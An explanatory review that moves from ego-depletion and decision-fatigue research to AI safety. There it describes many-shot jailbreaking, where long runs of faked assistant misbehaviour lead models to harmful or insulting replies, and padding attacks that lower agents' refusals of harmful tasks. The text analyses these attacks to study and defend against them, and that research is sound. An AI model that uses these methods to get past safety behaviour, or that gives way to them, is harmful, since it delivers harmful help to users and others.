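The statistics of the first study were also weak. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, noticed that it appears to have treated 1,440 Stroop trials as independent, although they came from only 60 people with 24 trials each. A careless person will make several errors, and these are not separate pieces of evidence about willpower. The number of independent trials that would carry the same information is roughly

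n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between trials from the same person. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,440 trials are worth about 436 independent ones. The published test would then have made chance differences look far more impressive than they were.

Carruth and colleagues repeated the study with 187 people and a preregistered analysis. They had people say the ink colours aloud, because reading a word aloud is harder to suppress than pressing the wrong button. They found no depletion overall and no sign that it depended on belief. Their study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 or more, so it does not rule out a small influence of belief, but the much larger multi-laboratory test of 2021 also found no such influence.

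Savani and Job reported that self-control improved later performance in Indian participants, who tended to think of it as energising. If some people get better and others get worse, the average effect could be close to zero, so the belief theory might explain why the large replications found nothing. But the two groups should then differ, and Carruth and colleagues looked for this difference and did not find it. According to Bermúdez and Murray, several other replications have also failed, and three studies found that people who thought willpower was unlimited became more depleted. Miyake and Carruth (2023) call the existing evidence "weak at best" in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*.

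Beliefs about willpower may still matter outside the laboratory. Bermúdez and Murray cite studies that link these beliefs to how students prepare for exams and how much emotional support people give their partners. But a person who often gives in to temptation has good reason to conclude that her willpower is limited, so the belief could result from poor self-control rather than cause it.

### Hours on watch

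The tasks in most two-task experiments last only minutes. Baumeister's sonar operators were on watch for much longer and had only one task. Psychologists call their problem the vigilance decrement, meaning that people miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them.

Researchers can show this decline by comparing the same person on the same job early and late in a watch. Because the comparison involves only one task, it is no evidence that self-control draws on a general reserve. A sonar operator who misses an echo at the end of a shift might have no trouble refusing a biscuit. She may have tired of that kind of attention, or her mind may have wandered because almost nothing happens on the screen.

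People may be able to hide the early stages of tiredness by trying harder. According to *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, activity at the front of the brain can increase during a long task while performance stays steady, and performance worsens once that activity subsides. *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks*, a study of people keeping watch, also found that one frontal area was more active just before performance changed in participants with low self-control. That result came from one of many comparisons across brain areas and periods, so it needs repeating.

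After a memory task, brain activity also took several minutes to return to its earlier pattern, and longer if the task had been harder. The reserve formula predicts this kind of aftereffect, which grows with effort and fades with rest, but a slow return to normal does not show that the brain had run short of anything.

### A day of hard thinking

Wiehler and colleagues kept 40 people at a computer for six and a quarter hours. They gave 24 people hard versions of two tasks and 16 people easy versions. A letter appeared every 1.6 seconds. In one task, the hard group compared each letter with the one three places earlier, while the easy group compared it with the one just before. In the other task, both groups sorted letters by one of two rules, but the hard group had to switch rules far more often.

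About once a minute, participants chose between a small, easily obtained reward and 50 euros that came later, required 30 minutes of hard mental work or cycling, or depended on a riskier lottery. Over the day, the hard group increasingly chose the sooner and easier options, while the easy group did not. The lottery choices did not shift, which suggests that the hard group had become less willing to wait or make an effort, but not more cautious in general.

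The usual signs of tiredness would not have revealed this. Both groups kept answering more than 80% of the letters correctly, and accuracy fell no faster in the hard group. Both groups also reported growing about equally tired over the day. Participants earned money for correct answers, so the hard group may have kept up their performance on the letters and saved effort elsewhere.

The researchers also used scans to measure glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people override habits. Neurons release this chemical to excite one another, but too much of it outside the cells can disrupt their signals and damage the neurons. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate than the easy group in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the visual cortex.

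Glutamate levels differed between the groups mainly because they fell in the easy group, so news of a glutamate "build-up" is slightly misleading. Wiehler and colleagues had expected a rise in the hard group. They suggest that glutamate was already high in the morning, when everyone was getting used to the scanner, and that only the easy group had a chance to clear it. A second measure, of how freely glutamate and a related chemical moved, rose in the hard group. This might mean that more glutamate had collected outside the cells, but the researchers mention other possible reasons.

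In their explanation, mental work leaves a waste product that the brain has to clear, and control becomes more costly as the waste accumulates. They model the amount of waste, X, roughly like this:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + aEₜ − kXₜ

Effort adds to the waste at rate a, and the brain clears a fraction k of it at each step. This looks like the opposite of a draining reserve, but the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour. If M is the most waste the brain can tolerate, the remaining room is R = M − X, and

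Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − aEₜ + k(M − Rₜ)

This is the same formula as for a reserve that recovers fastest when it is lowest. People will slow down as they work and recover as they rest whether something is building up in the brain or running out. Only measuring what is in the brain can show which is happening.

The glutamate results do not yet show that glutamate causes the change in choices. People whose glutamate measure on the movement scan rose more also shifted more towards easy options (a correlation of 0.43), but the correlation with the glutamate level itself was not significant. More glutamate is also not always associated with less effort. *Neurometabolic predictors of mental effort in the frontal cortex* looked at a different frontal area and found that people with middling glutamate levels made the most effort.

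In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation. People became less willing to work for a reward, but the researchers' model of their choices indicated that past effort tired them less. The area therefore seems to help people take on hard work and also to contribute to the fatigue that follows. The experiment doesn't show whether glutamate is responsible.

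### Parts of the brain that doze

*Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues, 2024) tested a different explanation. One group spent 45 minutes on tasks that required self-control, which were hiding their emotions, giving false answers and doing a Stroop task. A control group did similar tasks without having to restrain themselves. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 44 people through electrodes on the scalp.

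Slow waves of the kind seen in deep sleep increased more at the front of the brain in people who had done the self-control tasks than in the control group. In awake animals, such waves reflect moments when groups of neurons fall silent. Parts of a person's brain could therefore briefly behave as if asleep while she is awake.

The participants then played games for money. In one, two players each chose whether to share something peacefully or try to seize it. In the control group, 86% chose peace, compared with 41% of those who had used self-control. The result was similar in a second experiment with 403 people, without brain recordings. That experiment also included a different game in which players could punish others. Tired players became less likely to punish cheats and more likely to punish someone at random.

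This is some evidence that a long first task can affect a very different kind of behaviour, which the 2025 multi-laboratory test could not show. But choosing to fight in a game is not obviously a failure of self-control, because it can be the winning move against a peaceful opponent. Other games, which tested generosity and fairness, showed no effect.

The same participants also did a go/no-go task, which tests self-control much more directly, and the groups did not differ in accuracy or speed, although people in the 2025 test did worse on this kind of task after 30 to 40 minutes of work. Ordali and colleagues think their participants were still learning the task and that practice cancelled out the fatigue. They also accept that they have not shown that the sleep-like waves caused the more aggressive choices. The self-control group did not report feeling more tired than the control group,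 so they did not notice whatever had changed.

### Judges, doctors and nurses

If a day of letter tasks makes people prefer the easy option, a day of real decisions might do the same. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) define decision fatigue as a gradual shift towards less mentally demanding decisions after long periods of deciding.

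The most famous example comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes a study in which Danziger and colleagues found that boards were much more likely to rule in a prisoner's favour early in the day, and that the rate of favourable rulings returned to its morning level after lunch. The usual explanation is that refusing parole is the safe choice, and tired judges fall back on it.

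The study of judges is convincing only if the cases heard before lunch are similar to those heard after it. If successful applications take longer to hear, and judges avoid starting long cases just before a break, the last cases of the morning would mostly be refusals even if the judges were not tired. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, report that critics mainly say the study exaggerates the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of courts have had mixed results.

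Researchers have since reported decision fatigue in many professions. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One of them analysed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. Other studies have found that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day. Andersson and colleagues object that researchers can fit the theory to almost any pattern after the fact. For example, researchers could attribute tired nurses' shorter calls to less careful work and their longer calls to slower thinking.

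To avoid this, they fixed their predictions before obtaining the data, which came from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. They started from an economic theory in which taking in information has a cost, λ. The probability that a nurse gives rating i is then

P(i) = pᵢ exp(uᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(uⱼ/λ)

where pᵢ is how often she gives that rating overall and uᵢ is how well it suits this caller. When λ is small, she nearly always picks the best rating for the caller. As λ grows, the exponential terms all approach 1, and P(i) approaches pᵢ. If fatigue makes information more costly, tired nurses should therefore fall back on the rating they usually give. Andersson and colleagues also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, to be on the safe side.

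The study's best comparison used afternoons when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for about 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had started about half an hour earlier. Both groups took calls from the same queue, in practically random order. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, and they were barely more likely to give their usual rating. A comparison of calls before and after breaks found slight differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted. In each of the four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

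The study drew on 231,076 calls, but none of the main tests used more than 10,000, because few calls came at moments that allowed a fair comparison. That was still enough to detect an effect of 0.20, which the researchers chose because it was half the size of one they had found earlier in surgeons' decisions. A very small effect remains possible. The nurses also had software that guided them through the symptoms, which may protect them from mistakes that a tired judge would make.

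In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. The callers may have been different at night, since people with minor complaints can wait until their local clinic opens, but a researcher could easily have taken the rise as evidence of decision fatigue, with tired nurses becoming more cautious.

### If the short-task effect is not real

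If ten minutes of self-control has no effect on the next task, the reserve and belief theories lose most of their evidence, because there is no drop in performance that blood sugar could reverse or that beliefs could cause in some people and not others. The motivation and opportunity-cost theories lose some support too, but they can still help explain why people are generally reluctant to do demanding mental work.

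The vigilance decrement and the shift towards easy rewards after a day of hard thinking do not depend on the two-task experiment, though the shift is less certain because the evidence comes from small groups and one research team. The findings on sleep-like brain waves and aggressive choices also still stand, since both effects followed 45 minutes of work. The same is true of the poorer go/no-go performance in the 2025 test, which has the strongest evidence of any of these carry-over effects. Decision fatigue could also exist without ego depletion, but the findings on nurses are a reason not to infer it from the time of day.

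These findings do not require a single reserve that all acts of self-control use up. Fatigue in the parts of the brain that have been in use, or people becoming less willing to make an effort, would explain them at least as well. Boredom and wanting to go home could also affect results on long tasks. Wiehler's and Ordali's teams removed much of this problem by keeping their control groups equally busy for equally long, though an easier task can still be more boring than a hard one.

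## Learning bad behaviour from many examples in the prompt

The evidence that people lose self-control is strongest after half an hour or more of demanding work. A language model can lose its safety behaviour without doing any work first. In many-shot jailbreaking, one prompt contains a very large number of examples of an assistant behaving badly, followed by a real request. The model often then behaves like the assistant in the examples, even though it wrote none of them.

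### From 5 examples to 256

Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic first measured this with hundreds of examples. Other researchers had already tried a few examples, but until 2023 a typical context window held only about 4,000 tokens, which left no room for hundreds of examples.

Most of their experiments used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They tested three kinds of bad behaviour: helping with harmful requests, giving yes/no answers that express a malign personality, and insulting a user who has asked something harmless. Five examples had no effect on the model's replies, but 256 changed them consistently. Claude 2.0 adopted the insults and the malign answers almost completely. On harmful requests, the share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

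The team also put the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Around 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the malign answers. The results on harmful requests matter more for safety, because a model that says "yes" when asked if it would manipulate people has not told anyone how to do it. A second group within the team, using its own code and a public set of requests, confirmed the harmful-request results for Claude 2.0.

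Anthropic measured the effect in two ways. The simpler way was to have a classifier count the model's harmful replies. But if the chance of a harmful reply rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a researcher who collects 100 replies will probably see none in either case. Anthropic also read the probability of a harmful reply directly from the model's calculation, which reveals changes of this size. A prompt with five examples can therefore make a harmful reply much more likely even if none appears among the 100 collected.

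### The power law

Measured by probability, the effect grows smoothly with the number of examples, n. Anthropic found that it follows a power law:

average of −log P(bad reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side is zero when the bad reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. C is the model's starting resistance, α is how fast the examples reduce it, and K is a lower limit that holds however many examples there are.

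Suppose C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example, the average is 4, which gives a typical probability of e⁻⁴, or about 2%. With 16 examples, the average falls to 1 and the typical probability is 37%. With 64, it falls to 0.5 and the probability is 61%. The average halves every time the number of examples quadruples, and there is no particular number at which the model's safety training suddenly fails.

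These percentages are easiest to interpret for yes/no questions. For longer replies, Anthropic measured the probability of particular harmful texts. Even a model that is certain to write something harmful is very unlikely to write any exact paragraph, so the trend in these probabilities is more informative than their size.

Anthropic compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones tended to have a higher α, meaning they picked up the bad behaviour faster. If α were 1 instead of 0.5 in the example above, the model would reach 37% after 4 examples instead of 16.

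### The same law for harmless tasks

The harmless tasks on which Anthropic saw steady improvement included six sets of questions on subjects such as logic, trivia and common sense, where the improvement also followed a power law. Anthropic treats this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning have the same mechanism. If they do, it may be hard to prevent one without damaging the other, and a model that could not learn from its prompt would be much less useful.

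The shape of a curve is only weak evidence about what produces it. For example, Anthropic mathematically analysed a simplified version of induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what came next. Two different mechanisms of this kind produced power laws, and Anthropic did not test whether either operates in a real model.

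The law may also be less general than these six sets of questions suggest. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compared ordinary models with one trained to learn from large numbers of examples. Going from 8 examples to 512 improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8%, and its accuracy fell between 64 and 512. GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance rose at first and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples.

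These studies measured how well models performed, while Anthropic measured the probability of a given answer, so the results do not directly contradict each other. If a model already answers a question correctly, the correct answer can become more probable without raising the model's score. But this cannot explain a decline in performance. Models may handle very long prompts badly, in which case a power law fitted to the first few hundred examples would poorly predict what happens after a thousand.

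### What training changes

Anthropic also tracked the power law while it trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest. It used supervised learning, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own replies and training favours those that score well. Both methods raised C, which made a bad reply less likely when the prompt contained few examples, but they did not reduce α, so additional examples still weakened the model's resistance as fast as before.

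The table illustrates this for training that doubles C from 4 to 8, using the invented values from above (α = 0.5 and K = 0).

| Examples | Typical probability of a bad reply, C = 4 | Typical probability of a bad reply, C = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% |

With one example, the training looks like a great success, because it makes a bad reply about 55 times less likely. But the right-hand column reaches 37% at 64 examples instead of 16, and 61% at 256 instead of 64. Doubling C has only quadrupled the number of examples needed. In general, the number needed to reach a given average, L, is

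n = (C / L)^(1/α)

so doubling C multiplies it by 2^(1/α).

Lowering α would help far more. If training halved α to 0.25 and left C at 4, the number of examples needed would be squared, from 16 to 256 to reach 37% and from 64 to 4,096 to reach 61%. Raising K to 3 would also help, because the typical probability could then never exceed 5%, however long the prompt, but Anthropic saw no significant change in K.

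Perhaps ordinary safety training fails because it contains no prompts of this kind. Anthropic therefore trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten bad examples. After supervised training, it tested prompts with up to 30 and found that C had risen again, while α had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave much the same result. After the supervised training, good examples no longer made a good reply more likely, but bad examples still made a bad reply more likely.

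The training can still help if a developer limits the length of prompts, because with a high enough C, an attacker will run out of room before the examples take effect. But developers want longer context windows, which give attackers room for more examples and so offset the training. Anthropic leaves open whether a different kind of training could lower α. Besides training, a developer can add warnings or example refusals to the prompt.

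### Examples as evidence

The power law describes how fast examples take effect but doesn't explain why. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model treats the examples as evidence about which character is speaking.

A model trained to predict text by many kinds of writers predicts better if it infers what kind of person wrote the text so far. Safety training makes the harmless assistant by far the most likely character at the start of a conversation. But if the assistant in the prompt has already answered 100 questions the way a psychopath would, a psychopath becomes the better guess for who will give the next answer.

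This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a belief on new evidence. For two characters, it says

odds after the examples = odds before × P(examples | bad character) / P(examples | usual assistant)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. Each example multiplies the odds that the text comes from the bad character, so it adds a fixed amount to the natural logarithm of those odds. If every example is 1.65 times as likely to come from the bad character as from the usual assistant, each one adds 0.5.

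In practice, later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this with a discount that grows with the number of examples, N, and arrive at

log-odds of the bad character = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, which safety training makes strongly negative, and γ is the weight given to the examples. α is the size of the discount, so a higher α means slower learning. It has a different meaning from the α in Anthropic's law.

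Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The formula becomes

log-odds = −6 + √N

Without any examples, the bad character has a probability of about 0.25%. This rises to 12% after 16 examples (log-odds of −2), 50% after 36 (log-odds of 0) and 88% after 64 (log-odds of 2). The evidence builds up gradually, but the probability stays low for a while, climbs steeply and then levels off. With these values, 5 examples would give about 2% and 256 would give more than 99.99%, much like the contrast Anthropic saw in Claude 2.0.

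This formula does not include a resource that gets used up. The model has not refused anything before the final request, so a reserve that refusals deplete would still be full. A closer human comparison might be a new employee who sees everyone in the office padding their expenses and concludes that this is normal there. She may do the same on her first day, even though she isn't tired.

### Testing the Bayesian account

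Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They used 1,000 statements for each of five characters: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who thought that life has no meaning. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would say each statement. Each character would answer "yes" to half of its statements and "no" to the other half, so the model could not match the character just by learning to say yes. The prompts contained up to 128 examples of the character's answers.

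They also changed the model's starting belief directly, through activation steering. This means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations, which pushes it towards or away from a character whatever the prompt contains. In the formula, steering adds a further term:

log-odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering and a is how strongly the model responds to it. If the account is right, steering should shift the whole learning curve, so that the model needs fewer or more examples to reach the same point. In the worked example, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would move the 50% point from 36 examples to 16.

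The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on data not used to fit it. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes for the bad character to become more likely than the usual assistant, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers also checked the formula on Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

The correlation of 0.98 is high, but the researchers tested the formula only on new steering strengths, not on new numbers of examples. The test therefore shows that the formula can predict the effect of a new steering strength, but not that a curve fitted to prompts with up to 30 examples would predict what happens at 128. The formula also has four adjustable values, and Bigelow and colleagues chose the discount because earlier work had already found power laws, so its success in matching the shape of the curve is not entirely independent support.

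The tests were also simpler than real conversations, which allow many characters. Each test involved only two possibilities, the character or its opposite, and a one-word answer. A model that agrees with a psychopathic statement might still refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual prompts.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested extrapolation in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small models on artificial text from five known sources, then fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. Their Bayesian formula had the lowest average error, 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

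Arora and colleagues then fitted the same kinds of formulas to seven publicly available models, the largest with 405 billion weights. The formulas' average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, too close to show which formula fit best. They conclude that models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian learning, but do not claim to have proved that models are Bayesian learners.

The formulas give different predictions for very long prompts. With the invented values above, Anthropic's power law gives a typical probability of 78% at 256 examples, and the Bayesian formula gives more than 99.99%. Different values would change these numbers, but if K = 0 the power law always approaches certainty more slowly. Someone who wants to know how safe a model is after 10,000 examples needs to know which formula is right, and a good fit at 100 examples is not enough to show that.

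### Why training might leave learning intact

The Bayesian account could explain Anthropic's finding about training. Safety training may lower the initial probability a model assigns to playing a harmful character, without removing what it has learned about how such a character behaves. With enough evidence in the prompt, the model can use that learning again.

Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one before its training as an assistant and one after. The assistant version started with a lower probability of unsafe behaviour, but as examples of it accumulated in the prompt, the probability rose to almost 1 in both versions.

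The invented numbers illustrate the problem. If training moves b from −6 to −12, the bad character becomes about 400 times less likely at the start, with its probability falling from 0.25% to 0.0006%. But the number of examples needed to reach 50% again only quadruples, from 36 to 144.

It may be possible to train away the knowledge as well. In the experiments on artificial text, Arora and colleagues gave their models further training on one of the five sources. A little of this training mainly changed the models' starting beliefs, while a lot also made them worse at continuing text from the other four. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers of real models may use too little computing power for assistant training, relative to the first stage, to produce the second effect. But harmful knowledge overlaps with useful knowledge, since a model without knowledge of how fraudsters write would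 also be bad at spotting fraud.

### Which examples count as evidence

If examples work as evidence, their content should matter as well as their number. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested this by mixing examples of an assistant helping with harmful requests and examples of it helping with harmless ones. If the model only learned that "the assistant always helps", both kinds would have the same effect.

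One study tested four publicly available models on 1,404 harmful requests, with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and used a classifier to measure how often the models refused. With the total number of examples held constant, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the length of a prompt matters more than its content.

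Dai and Patel then kept the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. In Llama and Gemma, this made the model refuse more often. They fitted the results with

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. For Gemma, β₂ was −0.20. By this formula, adding 63 harmless examples would lower a 50% chance of complying to about 30%. The harmless examples came first in the prompt, so they did not work by separating the harmful ones from the final request. Dai and Patel suggest that they remind the model of its usual character, a helpful and harmless assistant. In OLMo, harmless examples had no clear effect.

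An earlier version of OLMo, which had only learned to imitate good replies, gave the opposite result. Harmless examples made it more likely to help with a harmful request, as if it had learned a general rule about being helpful. The effect disappeared after the next stage of training, in which the model learns to prefer the better of two replies. Training can therefore change what a model learns from the examples in a prompt, as well as how it behaves without any. Dai and Patel did not test whether the same stage also changed the exponent in Anthropic's law.

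One of their results, that the order of the examples matters, does not fit the simplest version of the Bayesian account. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, Gemma's compliance rate was 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples were next to the final request than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points for Llama and 13 for OLMo. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues depends only on the number of examples, so order should make no difference. A Bayesian could reply that characters can change during a text, and that recent behaviour is better evidence of who is speaking now. That is reasonable, but it needs a more complicated formula than the one that produced the correlation of 0.98.

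### Newer models

The original measurements come from 2023 models, and most tests of the Bayesian account used small models. Dai and Patel tested four models, including Gemma 4, which dates from 2026 and was clearly susceptible. But another, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refused nearly as often with 128 examples as with four.

This could mean that OpenAI has found a way to stop a model from learning bad behaviour from its prompt, or that the model starts with a much lower probability of a bad reply. With b = −20 in the worked formula, 128 examples would leave that probability below 0.02%, but 400 would raise it to 50%. Counting refusals cannot distinguish these possibilities while nearly every reply is a refusal. Anthropic's other measure, the probability of a harmful reply, might distinguish them because it would show whether that probability was rising.

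In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, a related failure in which bad behaviour on one subject spreads to unrelated ones. They showed several of the leading commercial models of 2026 examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 questions, many of them about other subjects. Most of the tests used only eight examples.

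The researchers presented the same advice either as replies that an assistant had already given or as extracts from documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as extracts, and about 30 percentage points more often when it appeared as replies. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples that the researchers drew for each subject, and it remained when they left out every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime.

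One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. When the prompt presented the reckless advice as an assistant's replies, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. When the prompt presented the same advice as documents, Gemini suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

The difference makes sense if the model treats examples as evidence about who is speaking. A reckless reply from the assistant is then stronger evidence about the assistant than a reckless document, which is evidence about whoever wrote it. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could also explain their results. A model that simply continues the pattern in the examples will behave badly if the pattern is bad, without forming any belief about a character.

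Models also differed in which text they would continue. When Liu and colleagues told Grok 4.1 to carry on in the same manner, it gave misaligned answers to 35% of questions if the financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but to fewer than 2% if the advice appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini's rate differed little between the two cases.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 showed no gap between replies and documents. This is encouraging, but the test differed from the 2024 experiment. Liu and colleagues looked for bad answers to harmless questions, not for help with harmful requests, and eight examples are far fewer than the 256 that worked on Claude 2.0.

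They tried longer prompts on some models, but the effect did not grow as the power law would predict. In Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank with more, because the model began to refuse. Smaller public models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. A safety-trained model may recognise a long run of reckless advice as something to refuse more easily than a short one. If so, more examples would strengthen both the tendency to copy the behaviour and the tendency to reject it, and the outcome would depend on which grows faster in a particular model.

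## The effect of length alone

A prompt that contains 256 examples of bad behaviour is also very long, and its length might be part of the reason a model's safety behaviour weakens. Researchers can test this with padding, which is text added only to make the context longer. If safety behaviour weakens when the padding is neutral, the model cannot have learned this from bad examples.

### Padding an agent's task

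In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested padding on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. They used AgentHarm, a public set of tasks in areas such as fraud and disinformation, with simulated tools so that nobody came to harm. They chose the easiest of the four versions of each task, which spells out every step and names the first tool to use. This made it unlikely that an agent failed because the task was too hard.

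They tried four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction
- encyclopedia articles and textbook passages related to the subject of the task
- descriptions of other tasks, some of them harmful, with an instruction to ignore them

The padding came before the task, where it resembled text left over from earlier work, or after it. It ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, and in one case reached 800,000. Random tokens are the cleanest test of length because they have no content to influence the model. A list of other harmful tasks is far from neutral, and even an article on propaganda might make a model more suspicious of a request for disinformation.

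The table shows what happened as Hadeliya and colleagues added more random tokens after the task.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
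| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Steady up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

The two figures for Grok come from the same paper. Its abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the main text puts it at half its original level, which would be about 40%. Either way, Grok refused less as the padding grew, while GPT-4.1-nano refused more.

### Lost safety and lost competence

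An agent can fail to complete a harmful task because it refuses or because it cannot do the work. Roughly,

harmful task completed = (1 − r) × c

where r is the share of tasks it refuses and c is how well it does the rest. The score on harmless tasks gives an idea of c. For GPT-4.1-nano, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens of it. That is about a threefold drop, and Hadeliya and colleagues did measure a threefold drop on the harmful tasks. The loss of competence contributed more to it than the extra refusals did.

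In Grok, c reached zero at 200,000 tokens, so how often the model refused made no practical difference at that length. The dangerous lengths would be those at which an agent refuses less but can still complete the task. Grok's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, and its competence collapsed only between 50,000 and 100,000, but it did not complete noticeably more of the harmful tasks in between. DeepSeek did complete somewhat more of them with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, while its refusals dipped. This small effect is the study's best evidence that padding can make an agent more dangerous.

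Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals in GPT-4.1-nano. For example, a model that has lost track of its task might reply that it cannot help, and a judge could count this as a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, although its competence had fallen further.

Some refusals also came late, after the agent had used a tool. Long padding increased the share of refusals that came late, especially in Grok. An agent that looks up a victim's details before declining to write the threatening message has still completed part of the harmful task.

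The type and position of the padding matter as well as its length. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction and lowest when it was a list of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok also performed better when the padding came before the task, so the task was next to the point where the agent started work. Part of the apparent effect of length therefore comes from the distance between the request and that point.

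The study covered only four models, all from 2025. Hadeliya and colleagues reached most of them through an intermediary that may have applied its own safety filters, so some of the changes in refusals may have come from those filters rather than the models.

### Length against content

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that the length of the context weakened safety behaviour more than the content of the examples did. This conflicts with the account in which a model treats examples as evidence about which character is speaking. A page of random words is as likely to come from a conversation with a bad character as from one with the usual assistant, so by Bayes' rule, adding any number of such pages leaves the odds of the bad character unchanged.

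It also sits badly with Dai and Patel's finding that most models complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose.

Both findings could hold if length changes b, the starting log-odds of the bad character in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. Suppose that b depends on the total length of the context, T:

log-odds of the bad character = b(T) + γ × N^(1−α)

If developers do most of their safety training on short conversations, a model's usual character might be less stable at lengths that were rare in training, and b(T) would rise towards zero as the context grew. Padding would then weaken safety behaviour without supplying any evidence, and harmful examples would weaken it further. Hadeliya and colleagues similarly suggest that competence falls because long tasks are unlike the short ones in training.

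Nobody has fitted this formula. It predicts that padding makes models refuse less, but GPT-4.1-nano refused more, so b(T) would at least have to take a different shape in different models.

### Attention as shares of a whole

Another possible reason for length to matter lies in how a model reads its context. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a calculation called attention to set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The model gives each earlier token j a relevance score, sⱼ, and turns the scores into shares:

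aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The shares always add up to one, so when new tokens take a share, the old ones must lose some.

Suppose a chatbot's operator begins the context with a 200-token instruction, and every token gets the same attention score. The instruction receives 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in a context of 100,000.

The instruction can keep its share if its tokens score higher than the rest. With an advantage of δ over every other token, an instruction of n tokens in a context of T tokens receives

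n exp(δ) / (n exp(δ) + T − n)

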